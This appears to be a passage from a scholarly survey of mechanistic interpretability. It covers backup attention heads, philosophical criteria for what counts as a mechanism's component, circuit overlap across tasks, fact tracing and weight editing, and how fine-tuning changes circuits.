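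What backup heads do also depends on the text. Rushing and Nanda found them moving names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began moving names too. They suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first one does it and leaves a signal that it is done. The formula for E, x AND NOT A, is a minimal version of this idea. They also note that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to have backups, which is evidence against the idea as a general account.

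Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on after damage at all. They adjusted two of the name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, in steps from their normal output to their output on the same sentence with the names exchanged. At each step they measured how much every later head contributed to the preference for the right name. A head that switches on only after damage should stay flat for a while and then rise. A head that always responds to the name movers should instead follow a line:

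contribution = *b* + *γλ*

Here λ is 1 at the normal output, −1 at the exchanged output and 0 halfway between them. Each head has its own constants *b* and γ. A negative γ means the head helps more, or hinders less, as the name movers' signal weakens.

Of the ten heads they could test in layers 10 and 11, seven fitted such a line, all with negative slopes. Negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13, for backup head 11.2. Ahmad and colleagues label five of the seven as backup heads, but one of these, 11.6, is not among the eight that Wang and colleagues listed. Of those eight, four fitted such a line, 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response, and the method could not test 9.0 and 9.7 because they are in the same layer as the adjusted heads.

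The same pattern appeared in four larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a task of judging statements true or false, 68 of 81 directions had a reliable slope. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's higher figure, because replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting it does.

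These results count against a sudden switch, but they do not rule out a gentle curve, because the extra steps used to check the lines fell between the steps used to fit them. They also do not show that every backup head contributes to the intact behaviour. A head that only made up for a shortfall in the name movers' output would also follow a straight line, but it would contribute nothing when there was no shortfall. The slope measures how a head responds to a change in the name movers, but whether the head belongs to the mechanism of the intact behaviour depends on its contribution at λ = 1, which is *b* + γ.

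### Finding backups nobody has listed

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers measure only its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone, all in the intact model. Ablating components together can distinguish the two, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and nearly half a million triples to search. Their method avoids this search by starting with a set of heads already known to matter. It measures the effect of ablating each other head with that set present, then with the set removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows.

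Starting from the three name movers, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. Removing other trios of heads that did similar damage lowered the method's figure to about 40%, so it was not just picking out heads that become important after any disruption. With normalisation held fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth.

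Adding the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit built around the name movers also made it more complete. The difference between the circuit's response to removing the name movers and the full model's fell from 0.47 to 0.24, below the published circuit's 0.30. On a wider set of tasks in GPT-2 small, the growth scores agreed only weakly with a separate measure of repair (average rank correlation 0.12). The method also depends on the starting set, so it can miss two heads that compensate for each other if neither is in that set and removing the set doesn't change the balance between them.

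## Background conditions and shared components

A backup can belong to a mechanism even though removing it changes nothing. Something can also be necessary for a behaviour without being part of the mechanism that produces it. Cutting the power to a computer stops a language model from ranking "Mary" above "John", but nobody would include the power supply in the circuit. Inside the model, it is harder to tell background conditions from parts of the mechanism, because some components are necessary for nearly everything the model does.

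### The heart and the bottom bracket

Baumgartner and Casini point out that Craver's 2007 book treats a beating heart as only a background condition for completing a word from its first few letters. Mutual manipulability supports this classification if every component has to pass the top-down test. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, uses the test this way to exclude gravity from the mechanism for a memory task. Changing gravity's influence on the brain could change how someone performs, but performing the task doesn't change gravity. Similarly, stopping the heart prevents word completion, but completing a word barely changes the heartbeat.

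"Much as before" is a weak point, though, because a timed test may well speed up the heart, and the criterion sets no minimum size for the change. The heart is also part of the person doing the task, so it would then satisfy every condition and count as a component. The matched interlevel experiments avoid this result, because raising someone's heart rate does not make them produce a word, so the heart fails CR1e. But failing one of those experiments leaves a part's status undecided rather than ruling it out.

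Craver and colleagues count a bicycle's bottom bracket, the housing for the pedal spindle, as a component, although its case is much like the heart's. An experimenter can drive the bicycle by turning the spindle directly, but not by doing anything to the bracket. Craver and colleagues argue that the bracket still lies causally between pedalling and motion because it is part of an event that happens between them.

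Baumgartner and Casini reply that this puts the bracket between pedalling and motion in space and time, but not causally, since pedalling has no effect on it. The friction of the tyres and the weight of the frame also take part in events between the two, and pedalling causes neither.

### If the bracket counts, what doesn't?

To make sense of the claim about the bracket, Baumgartner and Casini consider a looser reading of causal betweenness, the modulation reading. On this reading, a part lies between input and output if it is on the route from one to the other or modulates that route. For example, oxygen modulates the route from a burning match to a forest fire. The match starts a fire only if there is oxygen, but it does not supply the oxygen.

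Such conditions are easy to detect from a distinctive statistical pattern. We normally can't infer the state of a bicycle's bracket from whether someone is pedalling. But among bicycles that aren't moving, a broken bracket is much more likely on one that someone is pedalling. The difficulty with the modulation reading is conceptual, because a condition that the input does not affect isn't causally between the input and anything else. Calling it the substrate or realiser of the process doesn't help, because that relation isn't causal.

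Craver and colleagues could say instead that a component is *either* causally between input and output *or* a standing condition of the process that connects them. Baumgartner and Casini think this leads to a dilemma:

- If every standing condition counts, then gravity, moderate temperatures and the presence of oxygen become constituents of almost any phenomenon on earth, and the notion of a constituent becomes nearly trivial.
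- If only the standing conditions inside the bicycle count, there has to be an acting whole, the bicycle, with spatial parts. Craver and colleagues dropped this requirement in 2021, and presented doing so as an advantage of their new account.

Restricting the conditions to those that operate between input and output doesn't solve the problem, because wind, rain and road friction all operate while someone is pedalling.

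The second option has fewer drawbacks than Baumgartner and Casini suggest. The 2007 criterion was incoherent because it demanded an ideal intervention on the whole. One can require components to be parts of the bicycle and still intervene only on the pedals. The requirement is hard to apply to mechanisms without a clear boundary, but a language model has a very clear one. Its weights and computation graph determine what is inside, which excludes the power supply.

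However, parthood narrows the list of components much less for a model than for a bicycle. It excludes gravity but admits every bias and normalisation step, because these are inside the model and its behaviour depends on them. Contrasts are a better way to limit the list. The heart is irrelevant to why someone completed "gar" as "garden" rather than "garlic", because it would have been beating either way, but it may be the whole explanation of why a patient stopped answering halfway through the test.

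### Standing conditions inside a transformer

These philosophers don't discuss transformers, but their distinctions apply to them. The closest counterpart to the bracket is a bias, a constant vector that a layer adds for every input. Like component C in the earlier toy network, a bias may be necessary, but replacing it with its value on another prompt changes nothing. If a bias raises the logit of "Mary" by 1 relative to "John" on every prompt, it helps explain the size of the model's preference, but not why the preference reverses when Mary gives the drink.

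Normalisation is different, because it responds to the input. Many recent models use a version that divides each number x*ᵢ* in the residual stream by the stream's root mean square and multiplies it by a learned constant γ*ᵢ*:

x*ᵢ* → γ*ᵢ*x*ᵢ* / √(mean of x² + ε)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Llama 3.2 computes the logits directly from the final normalised stream, with no bias added. The divisor is the same positive number for the whole stream, so halving it would double a logit difference of 4 to 8, but no divisor could make the difference negative. The final divisor therefore belongs in an explanation of how strongly the model prefers "Mary", but not of why it prefers "Mary" at all.

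The early layers are the hardest case. Mechanistic Validity compares the residual stream at layer 0 to a factory's power line. Every computation depends on it, so the paper excludes it from the indirect-object circuit and every other task-specific circuit. Mechanistic Validity presents this as an application of Craver's criterion, but the criterion implies the opposite. Altering the stream at layer 0 changes the answer, and exchanging the names in the prompt changes the stream. The stream is also part of the model, so it satisfies all the conditions for relevance. It also lies causally between prompt and answer, since all the model's information about the names passes through it. Excluding it requires a further condition, that a component be specific to the task.

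### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long had to distinguish brain areas that serve one task from areas that serve many. In 1988 Tim Shallice formalised the logic of double dissociation for this purpose. In a double dissociation, damage to area A impairs task X but not task Y, while damage to area B impairs Y but not X. The first result alone could arise just because X is the harder task, which almost any damage would affect first. The second result rules this out.

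Mechanistic Validity recommends applying the same test to circuits and recording in a table how ablating each circuit affects each task. The table below uses invented numbers for a circuit that picks the right name and one that picks a later year.

| Circuit ablated (invented data) | Fall in accuracy on names | Fall in accuracy on years |
|---|---|---|
| Name circuit | 60 points | 5 points |
| Year circuit | 50 points | 60 points |

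Ablating either circuit lowers performance on its own task by 60 points, so a researcher who tested each circuit only on its own task would find them equally good. But the name circuit is specific to its task, while ablating the year circuit also lowers performance on the names task by 50 points, so the year circuit is a general bottleneck or at least contains one. If that drop were 5 points instead, the results would show a double dissociation.

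### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran this kind of test on five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", indirect-object identification, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and an easier and a harder set of science questions. For each model and task, they proceeded as follows:

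1. On each of 1,000 prompts, they estimated the importance of every attention head and MLP block, and kept the top 10%.
2. They defined the task's circuit as the components that made the top 10% on at least half of the prompts.
3. They set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts for that task, then did the same for each of the other five tasks.
4. They repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons as the parts.

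They used two methods to estimate importance. The first, EAP-IG, is a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The second, RelP, holds the attention weights and the normalisation divisor constant when tracing a component's effects, which in practice treats them as background conditions. This can hide part of a mechanism. For example, the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, and RelP would not count that effect.

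| Parts and method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Reuse is the median share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses from zeroing the circuit than from zeroing a random set of the same size, as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap for a task is the drop in accuracy from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other five circuits.

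Circuits made of whole components were consistent across prompts, but ablating one harmed other tasks about as much as its own. Ablating a neuron circuit harmed its own task far more than other tasks, but few of the circuit's neurons recurred across prompts.

The gap is a good measure on average but can mislead about a single task. In the invented table, it is 10 points for names (60 − 50) and 55 for years (60 − 5), so the year task scores higher even though its circuit is unspecific. Subtracting each circuit's effect on the other task from its effect on its own task gives 55 for the name circuit (60 − 5) and 10 for the year circuit (60 − 50), so the more specific circuit scores higher. Both methods average 32.5, so this problem doesn't affect the averages that Li and Subramani report.

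A more serious problem is how much of the model the component circuits contain. The addition circuit includes 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama-3.2-3B, it includes all 28 MLP blocks and 29 heads. Removing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks probably leaves it unable to do any of the six tasks, in which case the ablation can't reveal differences between tasks. The circuits' size also makes their necessity scores hard to interpret. Li and Subramani meant each random set to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, but too few blocks were left to draw from.

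With only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. By 5%, ablating most component circuits harmed other tasks about as much as their own. Neuron circuits also became less specific as they grew. Their gap under EAP-IG fell from 29.4 points to 18.1 when Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%. Some of the contrast between components and neurons may therefore come from how much of the model each ablation removes.

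### What the shared parts do

Li and Subramani also split each pair of component circuits into the parts they share and the parts only one has, using only components that ranked in the top 10% on every prompt. Ablating the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the parts found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the parts found only in one circuit harmed other tasks about as much as that circuit's own task, or more.

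These shared parts must all respond to the input in some way, so they can't be standing conditions in the strict sense. Both methods are forms of attribution patching, which gives a score of zero to any component that never changes between prompts, so such a component never enters a circuit.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. The other three are attention heads, which Li and Subramani examined on 16 prompts per task:

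- Head 10 in layer 4 sends 76% of its attention from the end of the prompt to the token that marks the beginning of the text. That token is the same in every prompt and nothing precedes it, so what the head copies from there can vary only in strength. This makes the head nearly a standing condition.
- Head 18 in layer 15 sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, often to the words that matter for the task. It gives 34% to the digits in addition and 47% to the names in indirect-object identification.
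- Head 21 in layer 9 divides its attention between the first token and the body of the prompt.

The shared components are thus mostly MLP blocks. Each of the six circuits in this model contains roughly 30 to 45 heads, but only three heads appear in all six. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported in 2024 that GPT-2 Medium uses largely the same circuit to identify indirect objects and to answer questions about coloured objects, with 78% of the attention heads in common. They took this as evidence that the two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani object that component circuits overlap even for unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions. That warning is fair, but a large overlap in heads, like the one in GPT-2 Medium, is more informative than one that consists mainly of MLP blocks.

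The choice of method can affect which components a circuit contains more than the choice of task does. The overlap between two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. A researcher who finds that two published circuits are alike therefore has to check whether the same method produced both.

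A circuit can also be too general within a single task if it keeps only the components that recur across prompts, because it may leave out those that determine the answer. In indirect-object identification, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features instead of neurons. Ablating the 256 features common to at least half of the prompts again left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the most important features for each prompt cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 160,000 (e¹²). They conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name ("Mary" rather than "John", for example) differ from prompt to prompt.

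### Can a shared part belong to several mechanisms?

On the philosophers' accounts, a part used for every task can still belong to the mechanism for a particular task. Every mechanism is the mechanism of some phenomenon, so, as Craver and colleagues note, there is no mechanism of the worm as such. Whether a neuron belongs to the mechanism for reversing depends on what it does when the worm reverses, and it may do something else at other times.

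In *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*, Couch gives the example of the human eye, whose parts serve colour discrimination, brightness discrimination, distance perception and motion detection. Not every part serves every capacity. The lens system focuses light but plays no part in turning it into neural signals. The receptors in the retina do that, and destroying them would end all four capacities, so they would fail any test of double dissociation. Yet they clearly belong to the mechanism for colour discrimination. Krickel even uses generality to identify cognitive components. Leg movements pass the mutual manipulability test for finding the way out of a maze, but she doesn't want to call them part of cognition, so she proposes that a mechanism's cognitive components are those not specific to one behaviour.

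Requiring specificity would also have an odd consequence. Suppose a head copies names in the indirect-object circuit, and developers then train the model to use the same head for a new task without changing what it does on the old prompts. Under the requirement, the head would no longer count as part of the old mechanism, although the model still picks "Mary" in the same way. The previous-token and induction heads in the GPT-2 circuit already look general in this sense, since they perform the same functions on random tokens, which contain no indirect objects.

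Specificity is still worth measuring, because someone who wants to edit one behaviour needs to know what else will change. Li and Subramani warn that methods which rewrite whole weight matrices may disturb other tasks that use them. A low specificity score is also a reason to examine what a part contributes. Swapping the part's state between two prompts with different answers is a better test of whether it belongs to the circuit than removing it. Swapping one normal heartbeat for another wouldn't change which word a person says. But giving the first MLP block its "Colosseum" state while the model reads "Eiffel Tower" might well change the answer to "Rome". That would mean the block carries the information that decides between the two cities, however many other tasks rely on it.

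## Changing the behaviour by training: does the circuit change with it?

Baumgartner and Casini objected to Craver and colleagues that the phenomenon is the relation between input and output, so a new input changes the output but not the phenomenon. People might therefore call two different experiments top-down. In one, which CR2\* describes, the experimenter changes the input and records how the component responds. In the other, the experimenter changes the relation, by training the model or editing its weights, and checks whether the component has changed too.

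Mechanistic Validity holds that constitutive relevance requires the second experiment, changing the behaviour to see whether the circuit changes too, and that interpretability researchers rarely run it. Its example is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The experiment would be to train the model until it can no longer pick the right name, then check whether the name movers have lost the structure that lets them copy names.

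Changing the behaviour by training goes beyond what Craver asked for, since his activation experiments only supply a behaviour's usual conditions. Training is also a poor substitute for the ideal intervention that CR2 requires. At each step, the training algorithm computes how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights at once. If a name mover head changes, it does so because training altered it or something upstream of it, not because the behaviour changed. Training is a common cause of both changes, just as a new prompt is.

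### What training could do to the toy network

In the earlier toy network, A carries the signal, B merely correlates with it and C is a standing condition. Suppose someone trains this network until its output y stays off whatever the input x. Training could do this in at least three ways:

| How training removes the behaviour | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stops copying x | Changes | Same | Same |
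| C drops to 0 | Same | Same | Changes |
| A new component blocks the output whenever x is on | Same | Same | Same |

Component A carried the signal before training in all three cases, but training changed it in only one. So a component that training leaves unchanged may still have been part of the mechanism.

Training never changes B, because a weight that can't affect the output gets no adjustment from the error. The test can therefore rule out B, but it will rule out few heads in a transformer, where nearly every head affects the error slightly and so will change. The test is still useful because training can alter C, which no change of input ever does, so it can expose standing conditions that ordinary top-down experiments miss.

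### Tracing and editing a fact

Much of the evidence on changing a model's weights comes from factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They used causal tracing, a form of denoising that corrupts the subject's name in the prompt with random noise. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", a state's indirect effect is how much restoring its clean value raises the probability of "Seattle" in the noisy run.

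Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

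They then tested this by editing weights with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory that returns a value vector W*k* when it receives a key vector *k*. To move the Space Needle to Paris:

1. Find the key *k*\* for the subject, by averaging the block's hidden activations on the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 short random contexts.
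2. Find a value *v*\* by gradient descent. It should make the model answer "Paris" while barely changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that it returns *v*\* for *k*\*:

W′ = W + (*v*\* − W*k*\*)(Σ⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((Σ⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

Σ records how keys vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. The outputs for other keys change in proportion to their similarity to *k*\*. If Σ were the identity matrix and all keys had length 1, the output for a key with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to *k*\* would shift a fifth as much as the output for *k*\*.

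Meng and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, using false facts that the model should learn. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the percentages of successful cases were:

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Does so when reworded | Keeps the right answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
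| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but ruined most of its answers about similar subjects, so even training confined to one layer can be far from precise.

ROME worked best in the middle layers and on the last token of the subject, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation. But ROME is a bottom-up experiment on weights, because a successful edit shows that altering the block can alter the answer. It isn't top-down in either sense. Although it changes which answer goes with which prompt, the experimenter chooses the block to alter, so the change in that block isn't a finding.

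### Tracing doesn't predict where editing works

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.90 scores 0.89/0.99, or about 0.90. They then compared each score with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer.

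At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, so edits tended to do slightly worse on facts that tracing located there. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues' further experiments are harder to explain this way. They tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was nearly the same as in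 the tracing experiment, which was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

Tracing's failure to predict where edits succeed is not evidence that it misses the mechanism, since an edit might succeed in a layer that has nothing to do with storing the fact. But there are other reasons to suspect that tracing may miss it. The peak in the middle layers largely disappears when researchers swap words instead of adding noise, and a restored state contains everything computed upstream of it.

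A ROME edit could change the model's answer by overriding the original mechanism. All blocks add to the same residual stream, and ROME's second step searches for a vector that makes "Paris" the top prediction. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. Makelov and colleagues' finding that such edits can work through a normally dormant pathway fits this explanation well. A successful edit at a layer therefore doesn't show that the fact was originally stored there.

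Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing is meant to find where the model's representations carry the information, while editing is meant to find where best to intervene to change the model's output. This is the most reasonable reading, and overriding explains why the two answers differ. But it leaves open whether tracing correctly locates the information.

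Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. An earlier method picks the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, where a probe best distinguishes true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to those heads made the model more truthful, but worked much less well on random heads. When Wang and Veitch optimised the edit instead, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the whole model. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone was enough, and none of the five had scored well on the probe. The original comparison had therefore mostly shown that the fixed-vector recipe suited the heads chosen with it.

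### Training a behaviour away

In a proper top-down version, the experimenter sets the new behaviour and training determines which parts change. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) came close to the name-mover experiment described above. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sentences that end with the repeated name, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes through the data, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06.

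The name movers changed with the behaviour. Head 9.9 now raised the logit of the repeated name and lowered that of the correct one. The negative name movers also reversed and began to suppress the repeated name, while ablating the S-inhibition heads no longer made a significant difference. When Chhabra and colleagues copied each head's attention pattern from the retrained model into the original, the heads with the largest effects were mostly members of the published circuit. This result matters more than the change in the name movers, because some change was to be expected almost anywhere in the model. When they retrained the model on correct sentences, the heads returned to their old roles.

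In a second experiment, the sentences ended with a random name that hadn't appeared before. The name movers stopped copying the right name, but Chhabra and colleagues trace this to the S-inhibition heads, which now steered the name movers' attention away from both names. A name mover in this model might still copy a name if it attended to one. To tell whether the head itself has changed, researchers have to inspect its weights or give it its old inputs, as well as record its output.

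Training can also hide a behaviour while leaving most of its mechanism in place. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, discusses a common method that trains the model to do worse on the unwanted material. After this training, the model's representations of that material are far from its representations of text it has never seen. If the training had erased the knowledge, the two should be similar. *SoK* concludes that the model has learned to recognise the material and suppress its answers.

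In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea, that fine-tuning often adds shallow circuits which block particular responses in particular contexts. They made a model unlearn material in stages, intending each stage to add a separate block. Retraining the model on part of that material then brought back less of the rest, as one would expect if there were several blocks to undo.

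*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) suggests why removing a feature may be difficult. It studies small networks that pack many features into few dimensions, so that two features may use opposite directions along one axis. Deleting the axis to remove one feature would also remove the other. A network that still has to output the second feature must keep the axis, but it can stop outputting the first.

The same thing happens in reverse. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) fine-tuned models whose weights had been edited to add or remove a steering direction. In models edited to stop refusing requests, fine-tuning restored 69% of the lost behaviour but only about 1% of the removed direction, so the refusals must have returned mostly by another route. In both directions, a behaviour can change a great deal while the component under study hardly changes, as in the last row of the toy table.

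### Training that improves a behaviour

Fine-tuning usually aims to make a model better at something. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, asked whether the improvement comes from the old circuit or a new one. Their task lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F…") and asks what one of them contains. In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 heads that work out the position of the right object, pass it on and fetch the object's name. They then ran these same heads, with all others ablated, in three fine-tuned versions of the model:

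| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small added matrices | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. A new search in the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which included most of the original 72 and had the same functional roles. Some of these heads fetch the object's name, and copying their outputs into Llama-7B was enough to raise its performance to that of the arithmetic models. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhanced the existing mechanism.

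The heads seem to have kept their roles, but faithfulness overstates how well the old circuit explains the improvement. Accuracy rose by 16 points in the arithmetic models, and the original 72 heads running alone account for only 6 or 7 of those points. The faithfulness of 0.88 mostly reflects what Llama-7B could already do. If the phenomenon to be explained is the improvement, most of the explanation involves the added heads or their interaction with the original ones.

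Chhabra and colleagues found a clearer case of strengthening. After 100 training passes through correct sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference had risen to 26.83, and the original circuit came within 0.41 of the enlarged one they found in the new model. Even the negative name movers, which work against the right answer, grew stronger.

GPT-2 small was already good at that task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose arithmetic and other mathematical tasks that their models did badly at before training. The circuits' components mostly stayed the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much, relative to their number. The researchers take this to mean that learning a new skill chiefly rewires existing parts. Their counting method may explain some of the difference, because a component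 stays in a circuit as long as any one of its connections does. It is also not obvious that the circuits before and after training explain the same phenomenon, since the first helps a model produce mostly wrong answers and the second helps it produce right ones.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, report much larger shifts in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Critical components moved even on tasks the models had already mastered, including some with perfect accuracy at the start. Attention components moved more than MLP components. Their main measure adds up the size of the change in each connection's effect, so it can rise when the same connections only become stronger or weaker. That might reconcile some of their results with the earlier ones, but not all, since they also found that training replaced many critical components.

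How much of a circuit survives depends on the training method as well as the new behaviour. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards good ones. When each had reached its best performance on a new task, reinforcement learning had kept 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit. With both methods, how much a head changed did not match how necessary it had been to the original model, so the size of the change is poor evidence of a head's importance, at least when training for a different task.

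### Circuits that change while the behaviour stays the same

A circuit's parts can also change while the behaviour stays the same. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) describes work by Yao and colleagues, who followed the circuit for subject-verb agreement through the original training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M. Accuracy settled by step 2,000. After that, the heads responsible for agreement were replaced in all ten Pythia-410M models, although a few dozen important neurons largely persisted.

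An experimenter who trains a behaviour away needs to know how much a component would have changed anyway. One could train one copy of a model to lose the behaviour and another copy on neutral text for the same number of steps, then compare how much each head changes. A head that changes much more in the first copy is at least a candidate for being part of the behaviour's circuit.

The next step would be to put that head's original weights back into the model that has lost the behaviour. Dahiya and Blondin did something similar with the indirect-object task, according to *Representational drift in a code model*. They moved one suppressing head from a fully trained model into an earlier checkpoint of the same model, and recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that came with later training. But restoring a head can bring back a lost behaviour even if the head did not contribute to it in the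 original model. Training may have turned an idle head into a blocker, as in the toy network, and restoring it would then only remove the block. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to ablate the head in the original model.

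## Several circuits that pass the same tests

Even a single trained model can seem to have more than one circuit for the same behaviour. Two runs of the same search may produce different circuits that both pass the usual tests. An explanation is non-identifiable when the evidence fits several explanations equally well. The model might then contain several mechanisms, or the tests might be too weak to single out the right one.

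In 2025 Méloux and colleagues looked for every valid explanation of some very small networks that computed Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. According to Makou and colleagues, both of the usual strategies gave several answers. Starting from circuits, Méloux and colleagues found several that made no errors, and more than one algorithm that fitted each. Starting from algorithms, they could locate several in the same network. Larger networks had far more valid explanations.

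Two algorithms can fit the same part of a circuit. Suppose a neuron has inputs *p* and *q*, and the pair (*p*, *q*) is only ever (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). Then "output 1 if both are on" and "copy *p*" always give the same result.

### A network with sixteen correct circuits

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes an even smaller network, whose circuits one can count by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. The output is the XOR of all six nodes, which is 1 if an odd number of them are on.

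| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0 |

Equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂. The circuit {v₁} computes x₂ by itself. The circuit {v₂, v₄} shares no nodes with {v₁} but also computes x₂, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂.

Of the 64 possible sets of nodes, 16 give the right output on every input. All 16 pass whether the experimenter sets the other nodes to 0 or to their values from another input, because the nodes outside the circuit cancel out.

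Preferring small circuits narrows the choice, but Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality:

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | How many of the 16 qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of its parts breaks it | 5 |
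| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | 1 |

Even the whole network is quasi-minimal, because removing v₁ breaks it. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal but not subset-minimal, because removing v₂ and v₃ together does not break it.

A search that removes one node at a time, much as ACDC removes arrows, deletes v₆ and then stops, because removing any one of the remaining five nodes changes the output. It returns five nodes, although one would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that this kind of search always ends at a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This test isn't monotonic, since {v₁} passes and {v₁, v₂} fails. The usual faithfulness score isn't monotonic either, since the 26-head indirect-object circuit scores worse than a 13-head circuit it contains.

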